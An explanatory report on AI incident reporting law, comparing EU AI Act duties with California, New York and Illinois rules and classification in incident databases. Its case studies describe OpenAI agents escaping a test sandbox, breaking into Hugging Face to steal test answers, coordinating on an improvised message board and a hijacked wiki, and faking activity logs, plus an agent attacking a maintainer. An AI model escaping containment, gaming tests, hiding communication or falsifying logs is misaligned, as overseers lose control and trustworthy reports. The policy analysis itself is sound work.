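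Near misses are also useful because serious harm is rare. Suppose agents escape their controls 100 times a year and two of the escapes cause harm. A model update then doubles the escapes to 200 and the expected number of harmful ones to four. A regulator that counted only harmful escapes could not be confident that anything had changed, because at the old rate four or more would occur by chance in about one year in seven. Counting every escape would show the change clearly, provided that companies reported as fully as before.

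GovAI's September brief recommends that mandatory reporting cover near misses, as well as incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. Voluntary investigations of some of the summer's break-ins produced concrete lessons, and GovAI warns that future failures could be just as informative without triggering any legal duty to report. It also recommends independent investigations of sufficiently serious near misses.

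The main practical objection is the volume of reports. Sidhu and colleagues note that developers' automated monitors already produce many alerts that people must check, and McGregor described the number of misuse cases as "approaching an infinity". If every blocked request for malware were a near miss, the important reports would be hard to find. Atherton and McGregor avoid this by excluding cases where safeguards worked as designed, and they warn editors not to treat every blocked attack as near harm. Their rule may exclude too much for frontier models, though, because a regulator would want to know about an agent that got past three safeguards before the fourth stopped it.

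The term "near miss" is also vague, because applying it requires a judgement about what would have happened. It is often unclear whether the intervention that prevented harm came from outside the system. Atherton and McGregor count a worker who cuts a robot's power as an outside factor, but their definition of an AI system can include its human operators. If a developer's staff stop an agent, a developer that prefers not to report could argue that the staff were part of the system and that the system worked.

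Mixing near misses with harms also makes the statistics unreliable. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), a paper on insurance for AI agents, combined actual harms, blocked misuse and legal allegations in one index, and acknowledges that the result is a very noisy signal. Counting near misses separately would fix this. CSET's categories could allow it, and so could the OECD's if they included a subcategory for near misses within hazards.

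A duty to report near misses is hard to enforce because reporting exposes companies to legal risk, and outsiders may never learn of an event that hurt nobody. In US aviation, workers can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which is not their regulator, and typically receive limited immunity, according to a forum post, *AI incident reporting a regulatory review*. GovAI combines its proposed duty with a trial of legal protection for early and candid reports. Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a compromise in which companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons materials, but could choose whether to report near misses. This is easier to enforce, but companies with the most to hide could stay silent.

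McGregor and colleagues suggest a different use for a category below "incident". A company could first report an event under that category, perhaps with penalties waived, and the event could be classified later. The company would not have to admit to an incident before anyone had investigated it.

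## Which incidents the law requires developers to report

The European Union requires AI developers to report "serious incidents", while California, New York and Illinois require them to report "critical safety incidents". Both terms cover far fewer events than the OECD's "AI incident", and an event can easily meet one legal definition without meeting the other.

| Law | Harm required | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | In force |
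|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | Providers of high-risk AI systems | National market surveillance authority, or the AI Office for some systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Disputed: August 2026, or December 2027 and August 2028 |
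| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code of Practice | The same, but the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches | Developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | "Without undue delay"; 2 to 15 days under the Code | August 2025 |
| California, SB 53 | Injury, death or catastrophe, except where a model deceives its developer | Frontier developers | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger, to a suitable authority such as the police | January 2026 |
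| New York, RAISE Act | As in California | Frontier developers | DIGIT, a new state agency | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | As in California | Frontier developers | State authorities | 72 hours | Beginning of 2027 |

### The EU's "serious incident"

Under Article 3(49) of the AI Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction of an AI system that directly or indirectly leads to one of the harms in the table's first row. The Act does not define "incident". The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) gives broad examples, such as a wrong classification, a sharp drop in accuracy or temporary downtime, so almost any fault qualifies if it leads to one of those harms.

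Article 73 of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act places the duty to report on the "provider", the company that develops a high-risk AI system and sells it under its own name. High-risk systems include software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers, and safety components of products such as lifts and medical devices. The provider must report if there is a reasonable likelihood that its system caused the harm or, after a death, if it suspects that it did. It can file an incomplete report first and finish it later.

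Whether a developer must report an incident depends largely on whether it counts as "serious". For harm to health, the Commission borrows its criteria from medical device rules, so a hospital stay or a lasting impairment would count. Harm that results from a human decision based on the system's output also counts, such as when a doctor relies on a wrong analysis of a scan, but harm from a user's unexpected error does not. To count, property damage should make the item unusable for its purpose and exceed 5% of its purchase price.

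A disruption of critical infrastructure is reportable under this clause only if it is both serious and irreversible. If an AI system cut off a region's electricity for three days and engineers then fully restored it, the provider would not have to report the outage under this clause, but would have to report it under the health clause if a patient died. The Commission's examples of irreversible damage include patient records that nobody can reconstruct and a substation that takes years to replace.

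The clause on fundamental rights lacks the word "serious", so a literal reading would cover a single act of discrimination. In its draft, the Commission limits the clause to infringements that interfere significantly with people's rights "on a large scale", such as a recruitment system that excludes candidates by ethnicity. But it gives no number, and it also uses one person's wrongly refused loan as an example of indirect harm. A company that sells credit-scoring software could not tell how many refusals make a reportable incident.

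Where another law already imposes an equivalent reporting duty on a sector, Article 73 requires providers to report only breaches of fundamental rights. The same limit applies to medical devices, and AI in cars and aircraft is outside Article 73. These exemptions affect the hospital and the bank whose tools run on the same faulty model. If the missing allergy puts a patient in intensive care, the toolmaker reports to the medical device regulator and owes no report under Article 73. The bank's bad loan is not covered either, because the loan breaches nobody's rights. The exemptions spare companies a second filing, but as a result no AI authority receives a report from either company.

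### When Article 73 starts to apply

The European Union's Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's main rules on high-risk systems, which are in Chapter III. Those rules now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, and White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* points out that the delay covers only Chapter III.

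Sources disagree about when the reporting duty starts for AI in many regulated products. According to *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"*, an entry in Digital Policy Alert's tracker of technology laws, it has applied since 2 August 2026. According to *Draft guidelines for public consultation on artificial intelligence*, from Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, it starts with the postponed rules in 2027 and 2028.

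The later dates seem the better guide in practice, because the rules that determine which systems are high-risk are among those postponed. The Omnibus also exempts most systems that reach the market before the postponed rules start, unless their makers later change the design significantly. The maker of a recruitment tool on sale today would not have to report incidents until it significantly redesigned the tool. Tools for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design doesn't change.

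The guidance is late too. The Act required the Commission to issue it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). The law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*), but Latvijas Banka still listed the text as a draft after the Omnibus had taken effect. The draft leaves some lists of examples unfinished, and the Commission has put off explaining how the duty fits with several other reporting laws.

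The Omnibus also changed who receives some reports. A company that makes both a general-purpose model and a high-risk system that runs on it will report to the AI Office instead of a national authority. The AI Office must then pass the information to the authority in the company's own country. The exceptions are regulated products, critical infrastructure and some systems for policing, finance and the courts.

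### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Article 55 matters more for frontier developers. It requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to track and document serious incidents and report them to the AI Office. However, the Act defines "serious incident" only for AI systems, and a model is a component of a system. The Commission addresses this gap through guidelines and the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which signatories can use to show that they comply with the Act.

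According to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI, signatories to the Code file a first report within 2 to 15 days, depending on the incident's severity. They then file updates every four weeks until they have resolved the incident, and a final report within 60 days after that. They must also look for incidents in outside sources, such as press reports and incident databases, and give users a way to report them.

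The Code goes beyond Article 3(49) by covering serious cybersecurity breaches, which developers have five days to report. These include the theft of a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, so the theft is dangerous even before anyone is harmed.

The Commission tells companies that a report is not an admission of wrongdoing, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. Uuk (2026) reports in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* that by November 2026 the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

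### The states' "critical safety incident"

California, New York and Illinois define "critical safety incident" identically, as Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, explain. The definition covers four kinds of event, and three of them require harm:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury;
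- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
- harm from a "catastrophic risk", a term that requires more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or damage above $1 billion;
- a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, in certain circumstances.

Some hypothetical events show how little the American and European duties overlap:

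| Event | EU, under Article 55 and the Code | California, New York and Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| A thief copies a model's weights, and nobody has come to harm | Report within 5 days | No report |
| A chatbot recommends a fatal dose, and one user dies | Report within 10 days if the model probably contributed | Probably no report |
| An agent hides its actions from its developer's monitors, without causing damage | Probably no report | Possibly a report |

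Each definition covers incidents that the other does not, so a developer cannot comply with both by following only one. Officials in Europe and California also could not rely on each other's reports, because California's would leave out the theft and Europe's might leave out the deceptive agent.

California requires little information in an incident report. According to the text of SB 53 on Counsel Stack, a legal database, the form must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of a model. State officials may pass reports to the federal government, but the public cannot obtain them through records requests. From 2027 the Office of Emergency Services must publish an anonymised summary each year.

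The office may also designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are equivalent to California's or stricter, even if the wording differs. A developer that declares it will follow the designated document satisfies state law by doing so, and violates state law if it fails to. If the Super Intelligence Force publishes suitable reporting standards, California could recognise them without amending its statute, which would spare developers a duplicate filing.

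### Reporting deception before harm

The deception trigger requires no injury or damage, but the deception must occur outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior" and must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk".

Suppose a developer's staff use an agent for routine programming, and it copies a restricted file, then deletes log entries to hide the copying. This looks like deception to subvert monitoring, and no test prompted it, but the developer must still decide whether it shows a greater risk of catastrophe. If the agent copies the file but leaves the logs intact, the reporting trigger probably does not apply, even though the agent broke the same rule against copying the file. If engineers had set up the situation to find out whether the agent would delete logs, the law exempts the result.

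Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot know whether these conditions hold until somebody has investigated, and a report is supposed to start that investigation. Deception is especially hard to establish if it depends on an agent's intentions. This uncertainty already mattered in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The state definition arguably did not cover the event, although Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, considers it reportable under EU law.

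Under Arnold and Llerena's proposal, deception or loss of control would be enough to require a report, but other incidents could require one too. Developers would report whatever is most likely to change the government's understanding of the risks, such as unexpected behaviour or a failed safeguard. Arnold and Llerena think this broad a requirement is acceptable if the report is short. The requirement would also be vague, since a developer would have to guess what officials already know, so Arnold and Llerena want agencies to have the power to write detailed rules and revise them.

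### A stress test on ten incidents

The hypothetical cases test the wording of the laws. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, used real incidents instead. They did not run these through the AI Act or SB 53 directly. They built their own framework for deciding when an incident needs an international response, drawing on AI laws and on rules from public health, finance, cybersecurity and nuclear safety, and narrowed 27 possible considerations to eight criteria:

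1. Causation: did AI contribute to the event, and how confident is the assessor?
2. Scope: does an existing exclusion apply, such as one for military systems?
3. Immediate escalation: did a model help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, did its weights leak, or did the developer lose control? Any of these is enough without harm.
4. Pattern: does the incident share a root cause with earlier ones within a set period? If so, assess them together.
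5. Harm: is there a recognised type of harm, and does it reach Level 4 (severe) or Level 5 (catastrophic)?
6. Spread: does containing it require several countries to cooperate?
7. Irreversibility: does permanent damage in one country affect others?
8. Near miss: did a narrow escape reveal a weakness that affects other systems or countries?

An assessor works through the criteria in order and reaches one of three outcomes. "Escalate" means the incident needs international coordination, "alert" means sharing information or offering support is enough, and "discard" means no international response is necessary. The assessor escalates an incident if it meets the third criterion, or if its harm is severe and spreads across borders.

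| Incident | Outcome |
|---|---|
| A Chinese-linked group used Anthropic's Claude Code for espionage against infrastructure in several countries | Escalate |
| Thousands of people used xAI's Grok to make sexualised images of others without consent, including minors | Escalate |
| Researchers reached an exposed database of Moltbook, a platform for AI agents, with about 1.5 million access tokens | Alert |
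| Chatbot users suffered psychological harm, with reports of hospital admissions and deaths | Escalate |
| A coding agent publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its contribution | Alert |
| Indian authorities stopped an alleged ricin plot in which AI's role was unconfirmed | Discard |
| Israel's military reportedly used AI to select targets | Discard |
| OpenAI allegedly did not warn the authorities about a user who later carried out a school shooting | Discard |
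| Russian military intelligence funded influence campaigns that used AI-generated news | Escalate |
| A pro-Kremlin network of websites planted disinformation in AI training data | Escalate |

Gomez and colleagues then varied the facts, such as the number of countries affected, to see when an outcome would change. They conclude that the framework works reliably for sudden, severe events in which AI's role is clear, like the espionage campaign. It was harder to apply to near misses and to harms that build up from many small events.

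The framework escalated the Grok images and the psychological harm as clusters, which requires at least Level 4 on the severity scale. Yet Gomez and colleagues report that neither reached Level 4 in any category under the scale's numerical descriptions. Both scored Level 3 in several categories, but the scale has no rule for adding these up. The escalations therefore seem to rest on Gomez and colleagues' judgement that regulators had plainly treated the harm as severe. The scale also does not account for who the victim is, so a fake sexual image of a child can score the same as one of an adult.

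The test is too small and too selective to show how often any law misses incidents. Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover particular kinds of risk and did the assessments themselves. They acknowledge that other assessors might have judged differently, and they report no measure of agreement between assessors. The two Russian cases share an entry in the AI Incident Database, so the ten incidents are not fully independent. The test is better at showing how a framework can fail, and Gomez and colleagues identify four design patterns that lead frameworks to miss incidents.

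Existing laws usually require reports only after confirmed harm, even when the danger arises earlier. A developer can tell that a model has helped someone with a weapon, but not what the person does next. Public health rules for smallpox avoid this problem by requiring countries to notify the World Health Organization of any case. Gomez and colleagues find only one comparable reporting requirement in the AI laws, SB 53's clause on deception, but they overlook the Code of Practice's rule on stolen weights. They also cite the section of SB 53 that protects employees who report, whose clause on stolen weights covers property damage as well as injury.

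Developers also cannot check some legal thresholds in practice. To apply the AI Act's clause on fundamental rights, a developer would have to list every relevant obligation and then find signs of a breach in its own data. The Commission's draft makes harm to health easier to identify, because a hospital stay is easy to recognise, but the hospital has that information and the developer may not. SB 53's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage is clear but very high. A cyberattack that affected 10,000 people and caused documented psychological harm could fall well short of it.

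Developers see even less of how open-weight models are used, which anyone can download and run, so Matias and Zhang want reports from the whole supply chain. Better reporting triggers would not help if everyone who had to apply them lacked the necessary information.

### Harms that accumulate

The other two design patterns concern harms that do not happen in a single event. Most AI laws assess incidents one at a time. At its peak, Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, and each might rate as a minor or moderate harm on its own. EU rules already require banks to combine incidents with the same root cause, and Gomez and colleagues' fourth criterion follows that example.

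How incidents are counted matters most under SB 53, because its catastrophic threshold applies to "a single incident". If a medical chatbot seriously injured 60 people in 60 separate conversations, the harm would exceed the threshold of 50 only if the conversations counted as one incident. Under EU law, each injury could be reportable on its own. Gomez and colleagues also criticise the EU for assessing incidents individually. This criticism is fair for small injuries but less fair for fundamental rights, because there the Commission's draft looks for large-scale infringements.

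Some harms have no clear beginning or end, so no particular day counts as the date of the incident. Gomez and colleagues call these "standing conditions". They cite OpenAI's estimate that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, roughly 500,000 people, show signs of serious mental distress such as psychosis or mania, and an analysis of 1.5 million conversations with Claude, in which fewer than one in 1,000 had severe potential to disempower the user, though the share rose between late 2024 and late 2025. If the condition itself triggers a report, the duty to report never ends, but if it doesn't, regulators may hear nothing about a harm that affects many people.

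The figures do not show how much harm the chatbots caused, because among hundreds of millions of people, many will experience psychosis or mania whether or not they use a chatbot. Gomez and colleagues describe standing conditions as harms that have already occurred, but a regulator would need to compare users with similar people who don't use the product before it could say that about all 500,000.

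They propose that regulators watch for abnormal changes, as banks do with fraud losses. Regulators would first agree on categories, because OpenAI's and Anthropic's measures overlap but don't match. Developers would then monitor those categories continuously and report when a rate exceeded a set tolerance.

Suppose the normal rate is 70 cases per 100,000 users a week and the tolerance is 80. A developer with 10 million users would expect about 7,000 cases a week, and chance alone would almost never push the number above 8,000. A developer with 100,000 users would expect 70, and would exceed 80 by chance in about one week in ten. Small developers would therefore need a wider tolerance or a longer measurement period. Regulators would also need to know when a developer changes how it detects cases, since that could change the rate even if users' health stayed the same.

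A trigger based on change would also treat the starting rate of harm as normal. If a chatbot harmed the same share of its users every week from its release, it would never set off the trigger. Gomez and colleagues allow for fixed limits as well, which could catch this, but someone would first have to decide how much harm is acceptable.

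## One event under several laws: the OpenAI and Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, when California's law had been in force for six months and the EU's duties for the largest general-purpose models for almost a year. OpenAI was running an internal test of how well several of its models could hack, including GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable research prototype that it never meant to release. It had switched off filters that normally block high-risk hacking. The test environment should have kept the models off the internet. According to OpenAI (2026), they found a way out, inferred that Hugging Face might hold the test answers, and broke into its systems to get them.

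The intrusion took place over the weekend of 11 to 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. It had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and to credentials for its services. On 21 July OpenAI said the agents were its own, and a week later it said they had also got into four accounts on four other services.

More details came out on 26 August. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI on 27 June, two weeks before the intrusion, that agents were using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the test could continue. OpenAI had also given access to investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety research groups. According to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, about 1,200 agents found the board, about 700 joined the attack,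 and agents faked parts of their activity logs. OpenAI limited the investigators to 18 days of activity, and they agreed not to assess its safeguards or response.

### California and the deception clause

California's Office of Emergency Services did not consider the breach reportable under SB 53. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold". New York's and Illinois's laws were not yet in force, but they use the same definition, so there would have been the same doubts about whether the breach was reportable under them.

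In a July commentary, Arnold and Llerena are less certain than Snow. The breach caused no injury, death or catastrophe, so only the clause on deception could apply, and that clause requires three elements.

One condition is that the models used deceptive techniques against their developer. They got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, but they may have just been using every means available to solve the task. In July, nobody outside the company could tell whether they had tried to hide what they were doing.

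The deception must also have happened outside an evaluation designed to elicit it. Arnold and Llerena think the breach arguably meets this condition, because OpenAI designed its test to measure hacking in a controlled environment and, as far as they know, did not plan for an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* takes the opposite view, that the statute expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. That reading seems too broad, because the exemption covers tests meant to provoke deception, and OpenAI's test was meant to measure hacking. If every internal evaluation were exempt, the clause would miss much of the period when a developer works with its most capable models and weakest safeguards.

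The hardest element to satisfy is that the event must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Agents that can hack on their own could do more damage, but Arnold and Llerena point out that the same is true of most improvements in AI models. The breach cost little money and hurt nobody, far short of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage.

The investigators' findings make the first element look stronger than it did in July, because agents that falsify their logs are much closer to deceiving their developer than agents that merely break a rule. The cooperation of several hundred agents in an attack might also bear on the third element, although the statute does not specify how much an event must raise the odds of a catastrophe. Snow spoke 16 days before these findings appeared. His office may still be right, but a developer that applied the definition in both July and September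 could have reached different answers about the same event.

Despite the definition, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, announced an investigation into the hack, using powers that do not depend on an incident report.

### The EU and the exemption for testing

OpenAI notified the EU's AI Office, but it may have done so voluntarily. Notification was mandatory only if the breach was a "serious incident" and the AI Act applies to a model under test.

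On the first, Fischer and Presta think the Act's definition arguably does not cover the breach, since it caused none of the harms the definition lists. The Commission's non-binding guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents. OpenAI has signed the Code of Practice, which does the same, so it would be awkward for OpenAI to argue that the breach was too minor to report.

The second question is more contested. Article 2(8) of the Act exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the breach therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. The model was unreleased, the evaluation was internal, and Article 55 applies to providers of models already on the market. He considers the gap structural because developers run their most demanding tests before release. He contrasts this with aviation,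 where independent investigators examine accidents on test flights as well as on certified ones.

However, the exemption does not cover testing in the real world, and MLex (2026) notes that nobody is sure how this applies to a model that escapes. Once the agents were inside Hugging Face's live systems, they were plainly acting in the real world, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that "real-world testing" means a planned trial. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, argues more generally that the Act may cover models a company never releases.

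OpenAI describes only the prototype as "pre-release", which suggests that GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale. If so, the exemption fits the prototype better than Sol, although OpenAI ran both with their safeguards reduced. Hannes Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be. A breakout that involved only an unreleased prototype would be a harder case.

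The Commission did not wait for lawyers to settle the point before investigating. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported on 14 October that the Commission was investigating both OpenAI and Anthropic, whose models had also entered outside organisations' systems. Both companies had handed over documents voluntarily, but *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. According to Uuk, the office wanted to know how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and what the companies had changed in response. A good report form would have collected the first two facts at the start.

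The AI Office could open formal proceedings in December or January, according to a Bloomberg report of 4 December relayed in Faisal (2026), *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic*. The proceedings could lead to the first authoritative ruling on how far the exemption for testing reaches. Until then, companies have to judge for themselves whether to report an incident. OpenAI submitted no formal report on a separate security incident known as "RubyGems", according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, which adds that the Act is not entirely clear about how severe an incident must be to require a report.

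### Data breaches and control incidents

Data-protection and cybersecurity laws put the reporting duty on a different company. The law firm HSF Kramer explains that the breached organisation has to report the breach, whoever or whatever the attacker was. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines a personal data breach by the failure of security and what happens to the data. The definition includes accidents and does not require a human attacker, so an attack by an AI agent fits it as written.

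The GDPR's breach notification rules apply only to personal data. On 16 July Hugging Face was still checking whether the intrusion had affected its customers' or partners' data. If it had, and if the GDPR applied to that data, Hugging Face would normally have had 72 hours from becoming aware of the breach to notify the authorities. The EU's NIS2 directive, which covers cybersecurity in important sectors, applies whether or not personal data is involved. Organisations within its scope must send an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, a notification within 72 hours and a final report within a month.

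Under these rules, two companies could have sent two authorities reports on the same event that were hard to match. Hugging Face could not identify the model that attacked it. If it had filed within 72 hours of its public disclosure, it would have had to leave the model's name blank, because OpenAI did not come forward until two days after that. OpenAI could name its models but would have known less about what they took. An official with both reports could have linked them by the victim's name and the date, provided that OpenAI's report gave both. A shared reference number, added once the two companies were in contact, would have let officials match the reports, and a shared category for the event would have added little.

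Criminal law is much harder to apply to the event than breach law, because it depends on a person's state of mind. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act requires proof that someone intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. Britain's Computer Misuse Act raises a similar difficulty because it requires knowledge and intent, and HSF Kramer notes that no case has yet tested how a court would apply those requirements to the operator of an autonomous agent.

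The definition that best fits the breach comes from the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA, which did not exist in July. Under that guidance, the breach was almost certainly a "control incident". OpenAI had told the models to hack, but only inside the test, and no outsider had planted instructions. The models left the test on their own and defeated the measures meant to contain them. The breach was also a cybersecurity incident under the guidance. Because the guidance is voluntary, neither classification would have obliged OpenAI to report the breach.

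### How the databases recorded it

The OECD's monitor of AI incidents and hazards gathers news stories automatically, and AI writes its summaries and the reasons for its labels. It has at least eleven entries on the Hugging Face breach, and it classifies the breach as an incident in at least eight of them and as a hazard in two.

The earliest entry, OECD's *Autonomous AI Agent Breaches Hugging Face Infrastructure* (2026), dates from 20 July, before OpenAI had come forward, and labels the event an "incident" on the basis of harm to property. A day later, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026) described the harm as disruption of critical infrastructure. Another entry, *OpenAI AI Models Escape Testing Environment, Breach Hugging Face and Other Platforms* (2026), listed human or fundamental rights among the types of harm.

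On 31 July the label changed to "hazard". *OpenAI Investigates AI Agents Escaping Containment and Causing Security Breaches* (2026) classifies the event this way because "no direct harm has occurred yet", although its summary reports breaches at Hugging Face and at Modal, a cloud computing company. The second entry with that label, *OpenAI's Codex Persistent Mode Causes Security Incident at Hugging Face*, attributes the breach to a new feature of OpenAI's coding tool, whereas OpenAI traced the breach to its hacking test.

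The entries also give different dates for the breach. *OpenAI AI Agent Escapes Containment, Hacks Hugging Face in Multi-Day Breach* (2026) dates it to 11 to 13 July. *Rogue AI System Hacks Startup, Triggering 'Skynet Day' Fears* (2026) dates it to 22 July, the day after OpenAI's announcement. Some entries combine events that others list separately. For example, *Autonomous AI Models Escape Testing, Attack Hugging Face, Prompting US Investigation* (2026) covers models from OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic together. Anyone who counted entries would therefore count the Hugging Face breach many times and might miss the Meta and Anthropic cases.

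The AI Incident Database, which human editors maintain, covers the breach in a single record, number 1604, with 12 reports attached. The record's editor dated the incident 11 July and noted that he inferred the date from Hugging Face's reference to the weekend before its disclosure. The record lists Hugging Face and OpenAI as harmed parties.

Most of this confusion arose because the monitor applied the OECD's definition separately to different news stories, some of them inaccurate, and reached different results. The definition itself covers financial loss and other harm to property, so a break-in that a company had to contain and repair is fairly easy to classify as an incident. The OECD warns that the monitor's entries do not represent its official views. A regulator would need to work as the AI Incident Database does, with one editor keeping one record of an event and correcting it as facts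 emerge.

### A German wiki and 20 visa forms

Two other cases from 2026 did less damage and are harder to classify. In the spring, OpenAI agents took over a dormant German-language wiki about programming and used it for two months to pass messages to one another, in about 18,000 posts. Outside researchers discovered this, and OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September. OpenAI called it misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued something their developer did not intend.

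OpenAI filed an incident report with the Commission. TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* reports that a Commission spokesperson confirmed the filing but would not give its date. The date matters because the Act requires reports "without undue delay". It is also unclear which of the Code of Practice's deadlines applied, since the agents stole nothing and nobody has demonstrated measurable harm. In California, the case did not fall under SB 53, according to Mission Local.

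The OECD's monitor treated the wiki takeover as part of the same event as the Hugging Face breach. *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026) labels the takeover an incident because the agents disrupted "critical online infrastructure". A dormant wiki seems unlikely to count as critical. Under the OECD's own definition, the takeover would be an incident if clearing 18,000 posts from the site counts as harm to property, and otherwise a hazard at most.

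Anthropic's case is milder still. Its model filed 20 incomplete visa applications on the State Department's live site. California's definition does not seem to apply, because nobody was harmed and submitting a form to the wrong site is not in itself deception. The EU's definition probably does not apply either. Even the Code's rule on cybersecurity breaches is a poor fit, because the department reported no compromise of its systems.

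Under the OECD's terms, the visa forms are probably a hazard, because false applications could cause harm if officials processed them. In the AI Incident Database, they might be a near harm if the department's staff prevented a harm that was about to happen, or only an issue if the incomplete forms would have led to nothing anyway. Only the federal agencies' October definition fits the case well, though a company could still argue that 20 unfinished forms were not a "significant" action.

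The number of events is also unclear. The model submitted forms in May and again in August, so a regulator could record one fault, two episodes or 20 false applications.

### Would a broader definition have helped?

California, New York and Illinois have gone further towards a common vocabulary than most regulators by adopting the same definition word for word. A developer that works out whether an event qualifies in one state therefore has its answer for all three. But the shared definition has a narrow threshold, and it did not clearly cover the best-known AI incident of the year.

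Whether a broader common definition would have done better is a separate question. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. Wiener was running for Congress when he said this and had his own record to defend, but it is easy to write a definition that includes the breach, as the October definition of a control incident does.

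The timing is more revealing. Suppose that every law had required a report whenever agents evaded their developer's controls, even if nobody came to harm. The deadline would then depend on when OpenAI became aware of the problem. One possible date is 27 June, when the monitoring tool raised its alert. Another is 16 July, since HSF Kramer understands that OpenAI learned of the breach only from Hugging Face's disclosure. OpenAI's own account adds to the uncertainty, because it credits its security team with discovering the activity internally. Using the deadlines now in the laws and the Code, the reports would have been due on these dates:

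| OpenAI becomes aware | 72 hours (New York and Illinois) | 5 days (EU Code, cybersecurity breaches) | 15 days (California) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 June | 30 June | 2 July | 12 July |
| 16 July | 19 July | 21 July | 31 July |

If the three deadlines had run from the alert, two would have passed before the intrusion began on 11 July, and California's would have fallen during it. An authority that received a report on 2 July would have had nine days to ask OpenAI to suspend the test.

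That assumes OpenAI would have recognised the alert as reportable. The staff on call saw agents using an improvised message board and did not think it serious enough to stop the evaluation, so they probably would not have thought it serious enough to report to a government. Even a broadly drafted rule would have failed if it relied on their judgement of the risk. Requiring reports of something staff could observe, such as agents communicating through a channel nobody had given them, would have had a better chance of working. But it would also have brought in many harmless cases, and officials would have needed a way to distinguish a message board that preceded an attack by 700 agents from one that led to nothing.

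## Failure and harm: how incident databases classify events

A failure is what went wrong in a system and why, a harm is what the event did to someone, and severity is how bad the harm was. A report prompted by OpenAI's June alert could have described only a failure, because the agents had not yet broken into Hugging Face.

AI can cause harm without failing. Hoffmann and Frase note that people can use it deliberately to hurt others, make mistakes in operating it, or use it exactly as intended and still harm someone else. For example, software that makes a convincing fake nude of a real person has worked as designed. Some failures also cause no harm, as when a chatbot recommends the wrong dose to someone who ignores it.

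Severity is easy to confuse with both failure and harm. In the first edition of CSET's incident taxonomy, as the AI Incident Database presents it, "moderate" severity covers both people who were injured and those who were nearly injured.

### Five collections

| Collection | Source of cases | Who assigns categories | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | News stories and other public documents, which the public submits or editors find | Editors write the records, and outside groups add taxonomies | Incident numbers up to 1,618 at the end of July 2026 |
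| AIAAIC | Public sources and submissions | Human curators | At least 342 cases |
| OECD AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor | News stories, which software groups into entries | AI | Over 14,000 entries |
| MIT AI Incident Tracker | Records from the AI Incident Database | A language model | About 1,600 incidents |
| Agent Incident Registry | 17 kinds of source, including security advisories, court records and the press | One curator, whose labels a second person checked | 487 records |

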